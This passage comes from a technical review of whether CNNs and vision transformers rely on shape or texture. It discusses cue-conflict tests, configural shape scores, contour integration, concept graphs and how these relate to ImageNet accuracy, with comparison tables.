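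The human results also show that the two tests measure different things. People almost always choose shape in the cue-conflict test, yet they keep more accuracy than any of the networks when shuffling disrupts shape. They may recognise an object from one intact part, or mentally reassemble the pieces. So a high score after shuffling doesn't mean that a network makes little use of shape. The network may have other cues available, or may be good at recognising shape from fragments.

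### Local contours and global shape

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that evidence that CNNs use shape often fails to distinguish local contours from global shape, the arrangement of a whole object. A network might recognise a wheel from its curved edge without using the wheel's position relative to the vehicle's cab. *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the position paper behind the talk, claims that standard CNNs consistently rely more on texture than on global shape when the two conflict.

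To test this, Kayyam trained small networks to distinguish squares from circles in 28×28-pixel pictures. In the 5,000 training pictures, every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. The shapes varied randomly in size and position. The 2,000 test pictures kept the same pairing, reversed it, or contained only one of the cues.

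All the networks did almost perfectly when the texture and shape cues agreed. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue-conflict and suppression tests both indicated a greater dependence on texture in this experiment. On ordinary photographs, however, Burgert and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with only shape preserved than with only texture preserved.

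The two sides disagree less about what CNNs use than their papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues also say that the shape information CNNs use is mostly local. Their plain ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy after coarse shuffling, which fits Kayyam's view that the network depends little on the overall arrangement. But people kept 96.5% of theirs, so this version of the test can be done without global shape, since a patch 75 pixels wide may contain an entire head or wheel.

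Convolution can't be the only cause of the texture bias, because Kayyam's experiment also found it in networks without convolution. A small ViT and a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. This makes it harder to accept Kayyam's argument that convolution causes the bias because its filters favour local patterns, and that more data or augmentation won't fix it.

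The textures may have been easier to learn. Stripes and dots differ all over the object, while a small square and a small circle differ mainly near the corners. Kayyam agrees that networks favour features that are easy to extract. A control experiment could train separate networks on each cue alone, then adjust the stripes and dots until both tasks were equally hard. If networks given both cues still relied on texture, the case for a built-in bias would be much stronger.

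The experiment also used no augmentation, so it can't rule out that augmentation would help. Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matter a great deal. They trained ResNet50s with the same basic recipe on ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Reducing texture did the most damage on the aerial and satellite images, where surface patterns often define the classes. Removing colour had a large effect on most of the medical datasets.

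Kayyam provides some evidence that architecture can affect how much a network relies on texture. A CNN with sparse activations, in which only some features are active at a time, relied less on texture without any change to the training data. But this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two other datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

### Texture around the object

Burgert et al. and Kayyam agree that spreading texture over the background distorts the original cue-conflict test. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), Tartaglini, Vong and Lake made the pictures and procedure more like those in experiments with young children, and found that networks preferred shape. Their pictures included cue-conflict images with a plain background, so that only the object had the conflicting texture.

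Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on these pictures in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Masking the background raised the shape bias consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, it raised the bias about as much as training on stylised images did. Some of the texture bias measured in the original test is therefore a response to patterns outside the object. Masking may also make the outline easier to see, so the smaller area of texture may not explain the whole increase.

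If a picture has a truck's outline and clock texture everywhere, a network's "clock" answer may come from the texture on the truck, the texture around it, or both. Geirhos and colleagues' formula counts all three cases the same way.

### The same patches in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues also tried to measure how much networks use global shape without putting it in conflict with texture. They used an image generator to make sixteen square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and, say, an elephant in another. A network that recognised only the textures of the patches would classify both pictures the same way.

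They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs, or 1.2%. Some of the scores were:

| Network | Training | Score | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% | 44 |
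| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images and captions | 77.8% | 56 |

The supervised ViT recognised only five more pairs than ResNet50. SigLIP, whose image network has the same basic architecture as the supervised ViT, recognised 39 more pairs than that ViT. Training therefore made a much larger difference than the choice between these two architectures. But the best scores all came from transformers, and the networks trained on captions were ViTs. Training a CNN the way SigLIP was trained would show whether the architecture also contributes to SigLIP's high score.

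Doshi and colleagues tested whether a network could solve the pairs using small clues where two patches meet. They used three CNNs whose features each depend on a region at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide and high. These networks scored between 1% and 6%, so such clues don't seem to be enough.

They also restricted attention in DINOv2. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle block could use only patches at most one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could use only more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore relies on attention across the image to recognize shape. The supervised ViT depended much less on distant patches, although its architecture also allows them to interact, so this kind of attention doesn't guarantee that training will produce strong global shape recognition.

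The final features differ too. In ResNet50, the features of a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches were still more alike than those of two wolves made from different patches. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on captions, shared patches had almost no effect by the last layers, and pictures of the same animal had more similar features. This is more direct evidence of how a final layer represents shape than the variance of edge weights is. But these two networks differ greatly in size and training as well as architecture.

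Shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64 across the 86 networks, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on the configural score. We would expect this if the training mainly weakens the response to texture, as in the example with 20 shape answers and 5 texture answers.

Shape bias was an even poorer guide to the use of backgrounds. Doshi and colleagues compared both scores with how much networks relied on the foreground in Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-9 dataset. The correlation was 0.76 for the configural score but only 0.32 for shape bias. Shape bias therefore left about 90% of the variation unexplained, and a network with a high shape bias may still make considerable use of the background.

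### Recognising an object from fragments of its outline

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can recognise objects from shape with almost no texture. They replaced the outlines in pictures of everyday objects, such as boots, lamps and trucks, with separate fragments. The fragments were either short lines that followed the outline or dots with no direction. To recognise the object, a network has to combine the fragments into a contour.

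For most of their analysis, Lonnqvist and colleagues used 120 fragmented pictures to train a new linear classifier on the features from each network's second-to-last layer. They tested 1,038 networks but compared CNNs with ViTs only among those trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. The CNNs averaged 32.5% accuracy and the ViTs 31.2%, where guessing would give 8.3%. The difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

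Lonnqvist and colleagues also calculated an integration bias, which is the accuracy with lines minus the accuracy with dots. A network that uses the direction of the fragments should do better with lines. The average bias was 10.1 percentage points for CNNs and 7.8 for ViTs. The difference had a p-value of 0.016, which isn't significant at their threshold of 0.01 but would be at the more common 0.05. The result doesn't support the idea that attention makes a network better at joining contours, since the CNNs had the higher average.

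Across all the networks, training set size mattered much more than architecture, and its correlation with accuracy on the fragmented pictures was 0.81. If a ViT trained on hundreds of millions of images recognises shape better than a CNN trained on ImageNet, the extra data may be the reason.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on a mixture of ordinary and fragmented ImageNet pictures. These CNNs had a higher shape bias than a ResNet50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, although they became slightly worse at recognising the full-colour objects. The integration bias of the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was barely half that of people. So a CNN can acquire a high shape bias in more than one way, and we can't infer from a high shape bias that the network is good at combining contours.

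### Shape bias and the concept graphs

It would be convenient if the concept graphs explained these results, for example if networks that relied less on texture also combined their concepts more unequally. Kowal and colleagues touched on this when they built graphs for versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 with different training. Some had learned from Stylized-ImageNet and others with SimCLR, the method that trains without labels. (Kowal and colleagues describe the first kind as training for adversarial robustness, although Stylized-ImageNet contains repainted photographs, not images altered to fool a network.)

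The graphs of these networks had fewer low-level concepts and were less compositional than those of the originals. Kowal and colleagues think this is probably because the networks relied less on texture and colour. Stylising a photograph changes its texture, and SimCLR randomly changes colours during training.

Transformers tend to have a higher shape bias than CNNs, yet Kowal and colleagues found that their final layer was more compositional in this sense. This is compatible with the finding that CNNs that relied less on texture were less compositional, because that finding compares CNNs with different training rather than different architectures. Together, however, the two findings show that no simple rule lets us infer a network's use of texture from its compositionality.

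The measure itself also gives no reason to expect such a rule. The edge-weight variance would be the same whether the truck concept represented the outline of the cab or the shine of its paint. The number of low-level concepts is more relevant, but some of these concepts help represent shape, such as one for a curved edge, and others represent texture, such as one for foliage, so a lower total could result from losing either kind.

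The texture explanation is also uncertain for the retrained CNNs. SimCLR changes the whole training objective, and networks trained with it were among those that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues turned the backgrounds grey. If these networks did rely less on texture, they still relied on backgrounds. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raises shape bias, but Doshi and colleagues' results suggest that it barely improves recognition of global shape.

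Kowal and colleagues didn't measure the shape bias of any of the networks in their graphs. Measuring it in the original five would be easy but not very informative, because with so few networks, a correlation between shape bias and edge-weight variance would have to be about 0.88 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level.

Testing the concepts themselves would be more useful. Researchers could take the regions behind each final concept, smooth their texture in one copy and distort their outlines in another, and measure how far each change moves the features from the concept's centroid. A truck concept would depend more on texture than on shape if smoothing the paint moved its features farther than distorting the cab's outline did. The two changes would need to be about equally strong, a problem that also makes Burgert and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Comparing the effects of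 the same two changes across networks would partly avoid this problem. The test would also show whether the larger share of texture neurons in ResNet50's middle layers leads to texture concepts in its final layer, or whether the network combines those textures into shapes before it computes the class scores.

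## Do these differences explain which networks are more accurate?

The differences described so far probably don't explain which networks are more accurate. Kowal and colleagues describe the transformers' more varied final edge weights as "potentially explaining" their better classification, but they didn't test this. Recent CNNs and transformers of similar size are also about equally accurate when trained on similar data, so there is little difference in accuracy to explain. And networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they combine the parts of an image.

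### What a test of the edge weights would need

The reasoning is that some evidence in a photograph is more useful than the rest, so a network that distinguishes important concepts from unimportant ones should classify better. This is plausible, since a crane identifies a tow truck much better than asphalt does. But the variance doesn't show whether the larger weight belongs to the better evidence. Weights of 0.9 for the truck and 0.3 for the road would have the same variance if they were swapped, but a network with the swapped weights would probably make more mistakes.

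With only five networks, researchers also can't separate the effect of edge weights from the effects of age, size, normalisation and training. If the two transformers are the most accurate, any trait that only they share will correlate with accuracy. A convincing correlation would need many networks from each family, trained on the same data with the same recipe, and would have to hold within each family. With fifty networks, a correlation of 0.28 would be significant at the 5% level. It would be better still to train copies of one network with an added penalty that makes the concepts' contributions more equal or less equal, then compare the copies' accuracy.

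Training alone can account for most of the accuracy gap between two of the five architectures, ViT-B/16 and ResNet50. *MAPS* (2026) lists an accuracy of 81.1% for the ViT-B/16 in TorchVision, PyTorch's collection of ready-made vision models. The standard ResNet50 reaches 76.1%, but a newer training recipe raises it to 80.3%, according to the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues (not the group that developed TCAV) on the reliability of the cue-conflict test. The newer recipe closes about 4.2 of the 4.9 points without changing the architecture, even though ViT-B has more than three times as many weights.

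An easy test would be to build concept graphs for both versions of ResNet50. Their final layers do the same calculation, so their edge weights would be comparable, unlike those of ResNet50 and ViT-b. If the variance stayed the same while accuracy rose by four points, the variance could hardly explain the improvement.

One result does fit the suggestion. Kowal and colleagues found that ResNet50s trained with SimCLR or on stylised images were less compositional than the original, and networks trained in these ways tend to be less accurate. Kim and colleagues list accuracies of 74.9% for a later version of SimCLR and 74.6% for training on a mixture of stylised and ordinary photographs. But these methods change much more than the edge weights, so two examples can't show which change lowered the accuracy.

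### Are transformers still more accurate?

Transformers' reputation for higher accuracy goes back to the original ViT paper. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained seven ResNets and six ViTs on 300 million images and compared their average performance on five datasets. The ViTs matched the ResNets' performance with roughly a quarter to half of the computation. The comparison was controlled, but its only CNNs were ResNets, a design from 2015.

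Which networks were more accurate depended partly on the amount of training data. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) trained all its networks for 400 passes through the data, with the same regularisation and augmentation. When trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, ResNets were highly competitive and did much better than earlier papers had often reported. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k helped ViTs more than CNNs, and a ViT with a few convolutional layers at the start then outperformed the best CNN in that comparison. However, the networks didn't all use the same image size. The CNNs used sizes chosen for each network, which were often larger than the ViTs'.

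Newer CNNs removed most of the remaining accuracy gap. Liu and colleagues, who built ConvNeXt, also made a version that keeps a 14×14 grid throughout, as a ViT does. They matched it to ViTs in number of weights and computation per image. At three sizes, the accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They took the ViT results from earlier papers that used improved training, so the training methods were similar but not identical.

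*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) reports that, at a much larger scale, CNNs matched the accuracy of ViTs pretrained with comparable computation, after both were fine-tuned on ImageNet. It also gives two reasons why earlier comparisons may have favoured ViTs: many used the original ResNet as the CNN, and the strongest ViTs had been pretrained with far more computation than any CNN.

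Results from 2025 and 2026 don't give either family a clear lead. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 networks. For one comparison they took a set of 46, excluded CNNs from before 2020, balanced the kinds of training and paired networks whose sizes differed by less than a million weights. Both families averaged 81% accuracy on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they had less control over other variables here than in their other comparisons.

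Among the networks in *MAPS*, the CNNs are slightly more accurate, with ConvNeXt ahead of Swin at all three sizes. But *ViT-5* (2026) describes an updated ViT that reached 86.0% accuracy when trained from scratch on ImageNet. The best earlier figures it cites are 85.5% for a CNN-based network and 85.4% for a ViT. The updated ViT's lead over the CNN-based network is half a percentage point, or 250 of the 50,000 validation photographs. This lead came from refining the ViT's components, and similar work on a CNN might reverse it.

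| Networks compared | CNN | Transformer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with a fixed grid and ViT, 22 million weights | 79.7% | 79.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| The same, about 87 million | 82.0% | 81.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| The same, about 305 million | 82.6% | 82.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt and Swin, tiny | 82.5% | 81.5% | *MAPS* |
| ConvNeXt and Swin, small | 83.6% | 83.2% | *MAPS* |
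| ConvNeXt and Swin, base | 84.1% | 83.6% | *MAPS* |
| Averages for networks of matched size | 81% | 81% | Hesse and colleagues |
| Best earlier CNN-based network and large ViT-5 | 85.5% | 86.0% | *ViT-5* |

Extra data still seems to help transformers slightly more than CNNs. In the averages by Hesse and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy from 82% to 84% for CNNs and from 81% to 84% for transformers. The two groups contained different networks, so the one-point difference in gains is weak evidence. Transformers may well be more accurate in a particular application or with a particular budget, but on ImageNet, with similar data and computation, they no longer have a general advantage that edge weights could explain.

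### Similar accuracy, different behaviour under occlusion

The occlusion study by Jiang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on how a network combines parts. Swin-T has almost thirteen times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50-C2, yet their accuracies are close, at 81.2% and 80.0%. Jiang and colleagues describe all thirteen networks as similarly accurate, but this is imprecise, because VGG19 reaches only about 74% in the list by Kim and colleagues, eight points less than ConvNeXt-T.

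Jiang and colleagues' normalisation experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only one part of the design. Batch normalisation removed most of the sub-explanations but lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point, which they don't count as a loss. If high accuracy required many sub-explanations, it should have fallen further. The number of sub-explanations may still have a small effect, and training each version several times would show whether the half-point difference is real.

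How a network combines parts may matter more when the image is incomplete. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues that removed a random half of each ImageNet photograph. DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet50's accuracy fell to 0.1%. On intact photographs, the two networks' accuracies differ by only a few percentage points. A property can therefore strongly affect the results of one test but barely change ordinary accuracy, because ordinary photographs rarely have half of their area missing.

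Jiang and colleagues leave open whether compositional behaviour is good or bad. They suggest that a network that relies on a few local features may be easier to fool with adversarial changes, and that a network whose confidence falls gradually may more easily give moderate confidence when the evidence is uncertain. They also note that ConvNeXt and Swin usually locate and outline objects better than distilled transformers do. But disjunctive behaviour could be useful when a system has to make a firm decision about a partly hidden object.

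CNNs and transformers appear to differ little in calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its chance of being right. In the matched comparison by Hesse and colleagues, the average calibration error was 0.0048 for CNNs and 0.0046 for transformers. But this comparison doesn't directly test whether calibration is related to compositional behaviour, because newer CNNs such as ConvNeXt can also have many sub-explanations. A direct test would need to count sub-explanations in the same networks.

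### Do the two families make different mistakes?

Two networks can be equally accurate but fail on different photographs. As a first check for this, Jiang and colleagues averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T (82.1% accuracy), Swin-T (81.2%) and ResNet50-C2 (80.0%). The combination, called an ensemble, was 82.9% accurate, better than any of the three alone.

Averaging the networks' probabilities can correct a mistake that only one network makes. Suppose that, for a photograph of a tow truck, the first network gives "tow truck" a probability of 0.40 and "streetcar" 0.60, while the other two give "tow truck" 0.70 and 0.65. The average for "tow truck" is about 0.58, so the ensemble classifies the photograph correctly. If all three had confused the truck with a streetcar, averaging wouldn't have helped.

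Averaging the three networks' outputs gives an accuracy of 82.9%, which is 0.8 percentage points higher than ConvNeXt-T's. That is a net gain of 400 photographs if the figures refer to the whole validation set. If the networks made mistakes independently, at least two of them would be right on 90.6% of the photographs, so a majority vote would be at least that accurate. Averaging isn't quite the same as voting, but the much smaller gain suggests that the networks share most of their mistakes. Some of these mistakes are probably due to ambiguous photographs or wrong labels, which would cause trouble for any network.

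We also can't attribute the gain to mixing architectures. Jiang and colleagues describe the experiment as a quick test, and they don't report a comparable ensemble from a single family. In their cross-testing, even Swin-Ts with different random starting weights didn't use exactly the same regions, so combining three Swin-Ts would probably also correct some of their individual mistakes. We could credit the difference between CNNs and transformers only if the mixed ensemble gained more than an ensemble of three equally accurate networks from one family.

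### Does shape bias predict accuracy?

The observed link between shape bias and accuracy depends on which networks are compared. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) studied 48 ResNet50s that differed only in training, because differences in architecture could affect both shape bias and accuracy and make the two seem related even if neither influenced the other. The networks that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to have lower shape bias. For example, TorchVision's newer training recipe produces a more accurate network than its standard recipe, but with a shape bias of 0.17 instead of 0.21.

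Adversarial training probably explains part of this trend. In the networks that Hesse and colleagues compared, it raised the average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72, while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes to the pixels, and the network may also lose fine detail that helps to tell similar classes apart. This could explain the lower accuracy even if attention to shape did no harm.

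Gavrikov and Keuper also tested whether shape bias predicts generalisation, meaning performance on images unlike those in training. They used corrupted photographs, sketches and other artistic versions of objects, and images altered to fool the networks. The networks that best resisted these deliberate alterations had a shape bias of about 0.5, and all of them had been trained adversarially. Outside that group, shape bias was only moderately linked to recognising artistic versions.

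Two other biases predicted generalisation no better overall. One was the critical band, the range of detail sizes in which noise disrupts recognition. The other was how well a network classified photographs containing only coarse or only fine detail. Networks that could use fine detail tended to do better on every kind of test except the adversarial one, but even the network best at using fine detail recognised only 9% of the fine-detail photographs on average. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation, even among networks with the same architecture.

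Hesse and colleagues found the opposite across their 326 networks, where shape bias rose with accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the larger collection mixes architectures, datasets and training methods. More training data, for instance, could raise shape bias and accuracy independently. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k increased average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.33 in CNNs and from 0.39 to 0.42 in transformers, and accuracy also rose. Extra data doesn't always raise shape bias, though. Gavrikov and Keuper mention a ResNet50 trained with 100 million additional images that performed better in general but still had a shape bias of 0.21.

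The same problem affects the link between accuracy and background use. Hesse and colleagues measured object focus by how well a network keeps its accuracy when the background comes from another class. Object focus rose with accuracy across the 326 networks, as Xiao and colleagues' results on ImageNet-9 suggested it would. In the matched comparison, however, transformers had slightly higher object focus than CNNs (0.93 against 0.92) but the same average accuracy.

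### Testing shape and texture on separate pictures

Kim and colleagues found two opposing trends with the same cue-conflict images. When they kept the ResNet50 architecture and varied the training, networks that preferred texture tended to be more accurate. When they kept the training similar and varied the architecture, networks that preferred shape were more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the test, and their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures.

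The new test has 20 classes with 300 photographs each. Ten of the classes, such as clock and hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, by texture. To make a shape picture, the researchers cut out the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they rearrange patches from inside the object, which removes the outline. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, compared with 78% and 42% in the cue-conflict test.

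The score depends on how high the right label ranks among all of the network's possible answers. For $N$ shape pictures, the shape sensitivity is

$$\text{shape sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the right label for picture $i$. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula with the texture pictures. Suppose that for four outlines of hourglasses, "hourglass" is the network's first, second, fourth and hundredth choice. The sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01)/4 = 0.44. Ordinary accuracy would be 25%, because it treats the second and the hundredth choice as equally wrong.

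Kim and colleagues define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A network with sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.8 therefore has the same preference as one with 0.2 and 0.2, even though the first uses both cues far better. The separate scores show this difference, and that is their main advantage over shape bias, which is only a ratio.

Across 32 ResNet50s with different training, accuracy rose with both sensitivities. Some of the results were:

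| Training of ResNet50 | ImageNet accuracy | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| TorchVision's newer recipe | 80.3% | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| A1, another modern recipe | 80.1% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| PRIME (augmentation that distorts texture) | 76.9% | 0.800 | 0.529 |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 74.6% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| SimCLR v2 | 74.9% | 0.587 | 0.430 |

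High shape sensitivity is not enough for high accuracy. PRIME scores almost as well as A1 on shape but is more than three points less accurate, and its texture sensitivity is much lower. TorchVision's newer recipe, the most accurate of the 32, is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, so its shape preference is only 0.503. This fits poorly with another conclusion by Kim and colleagues, that a preference for shape contributes more to performance. Accurate ResNet50s seem instead to recognise objects well from either shape or texture.

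Even so, better use of the cues may not explain why these networks are more accurate. Shape and texture pictures are difficult images of ordinary ImageNet classes, so a more accurate classifier should do better on them no matter why it improved. The modern training recipes also differ from the other methods in several ways, including augmentation and training time. To test for a causal effect, researchers could add outline pictures to one training run and texture pictures to another, keep everything else the same, and compare accuracy on ordinary photographs.

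The choice of classes also limits the result. Shape and texture sensitivity are measured on different objects, so a network that is good at recognising fruit could appear sensitive to texture. When Kim and colleagues used classes without one dominant cue, the test no longer detected the effect of training methods meant to encourage the use of shape. Many ImageNet classes probably lack a dominant cue too. A tow truck, for example, has a distinctive outline but also paint, tyres and warning lights.

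Accuracy also no longer rises with sensitivity to both cues when the architecture varies. Among CNNs with the same basic training, shape sensitivity rises with accuracy while texture sensitivity tends to fall. Kim and colleagues think this is because of the size of the receptive field. BagNet-9, a CNN whose features each depend on a region only 9 pixels wide, has an accuracy of 46.4%, a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. For ResNet152, whose features can depend on the whole image, the figures are 78.3%, 0.64 and 0.52. Across the CNNs, receptive field size and shape sensitivity had a correlation of 0.94.

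Kim and colleagues don't compare CNNs with transformers because their CNNs were trained with only basic augmentation, while their transformers were also trained on mixed images. Their figures show that such a comparison could mislead. The standard ResNet50 is much less sensitive to shape and texture than ViT-S, which has sensitivities of 0.746 to shape and 0.667 to texture and an accuracy of 78.6%. When trained with TorchVision's newer recipe, ResNet50 is as sensitive to shape as ViT-S, more sensitive to texture and 1.7 percentage points more accurate.
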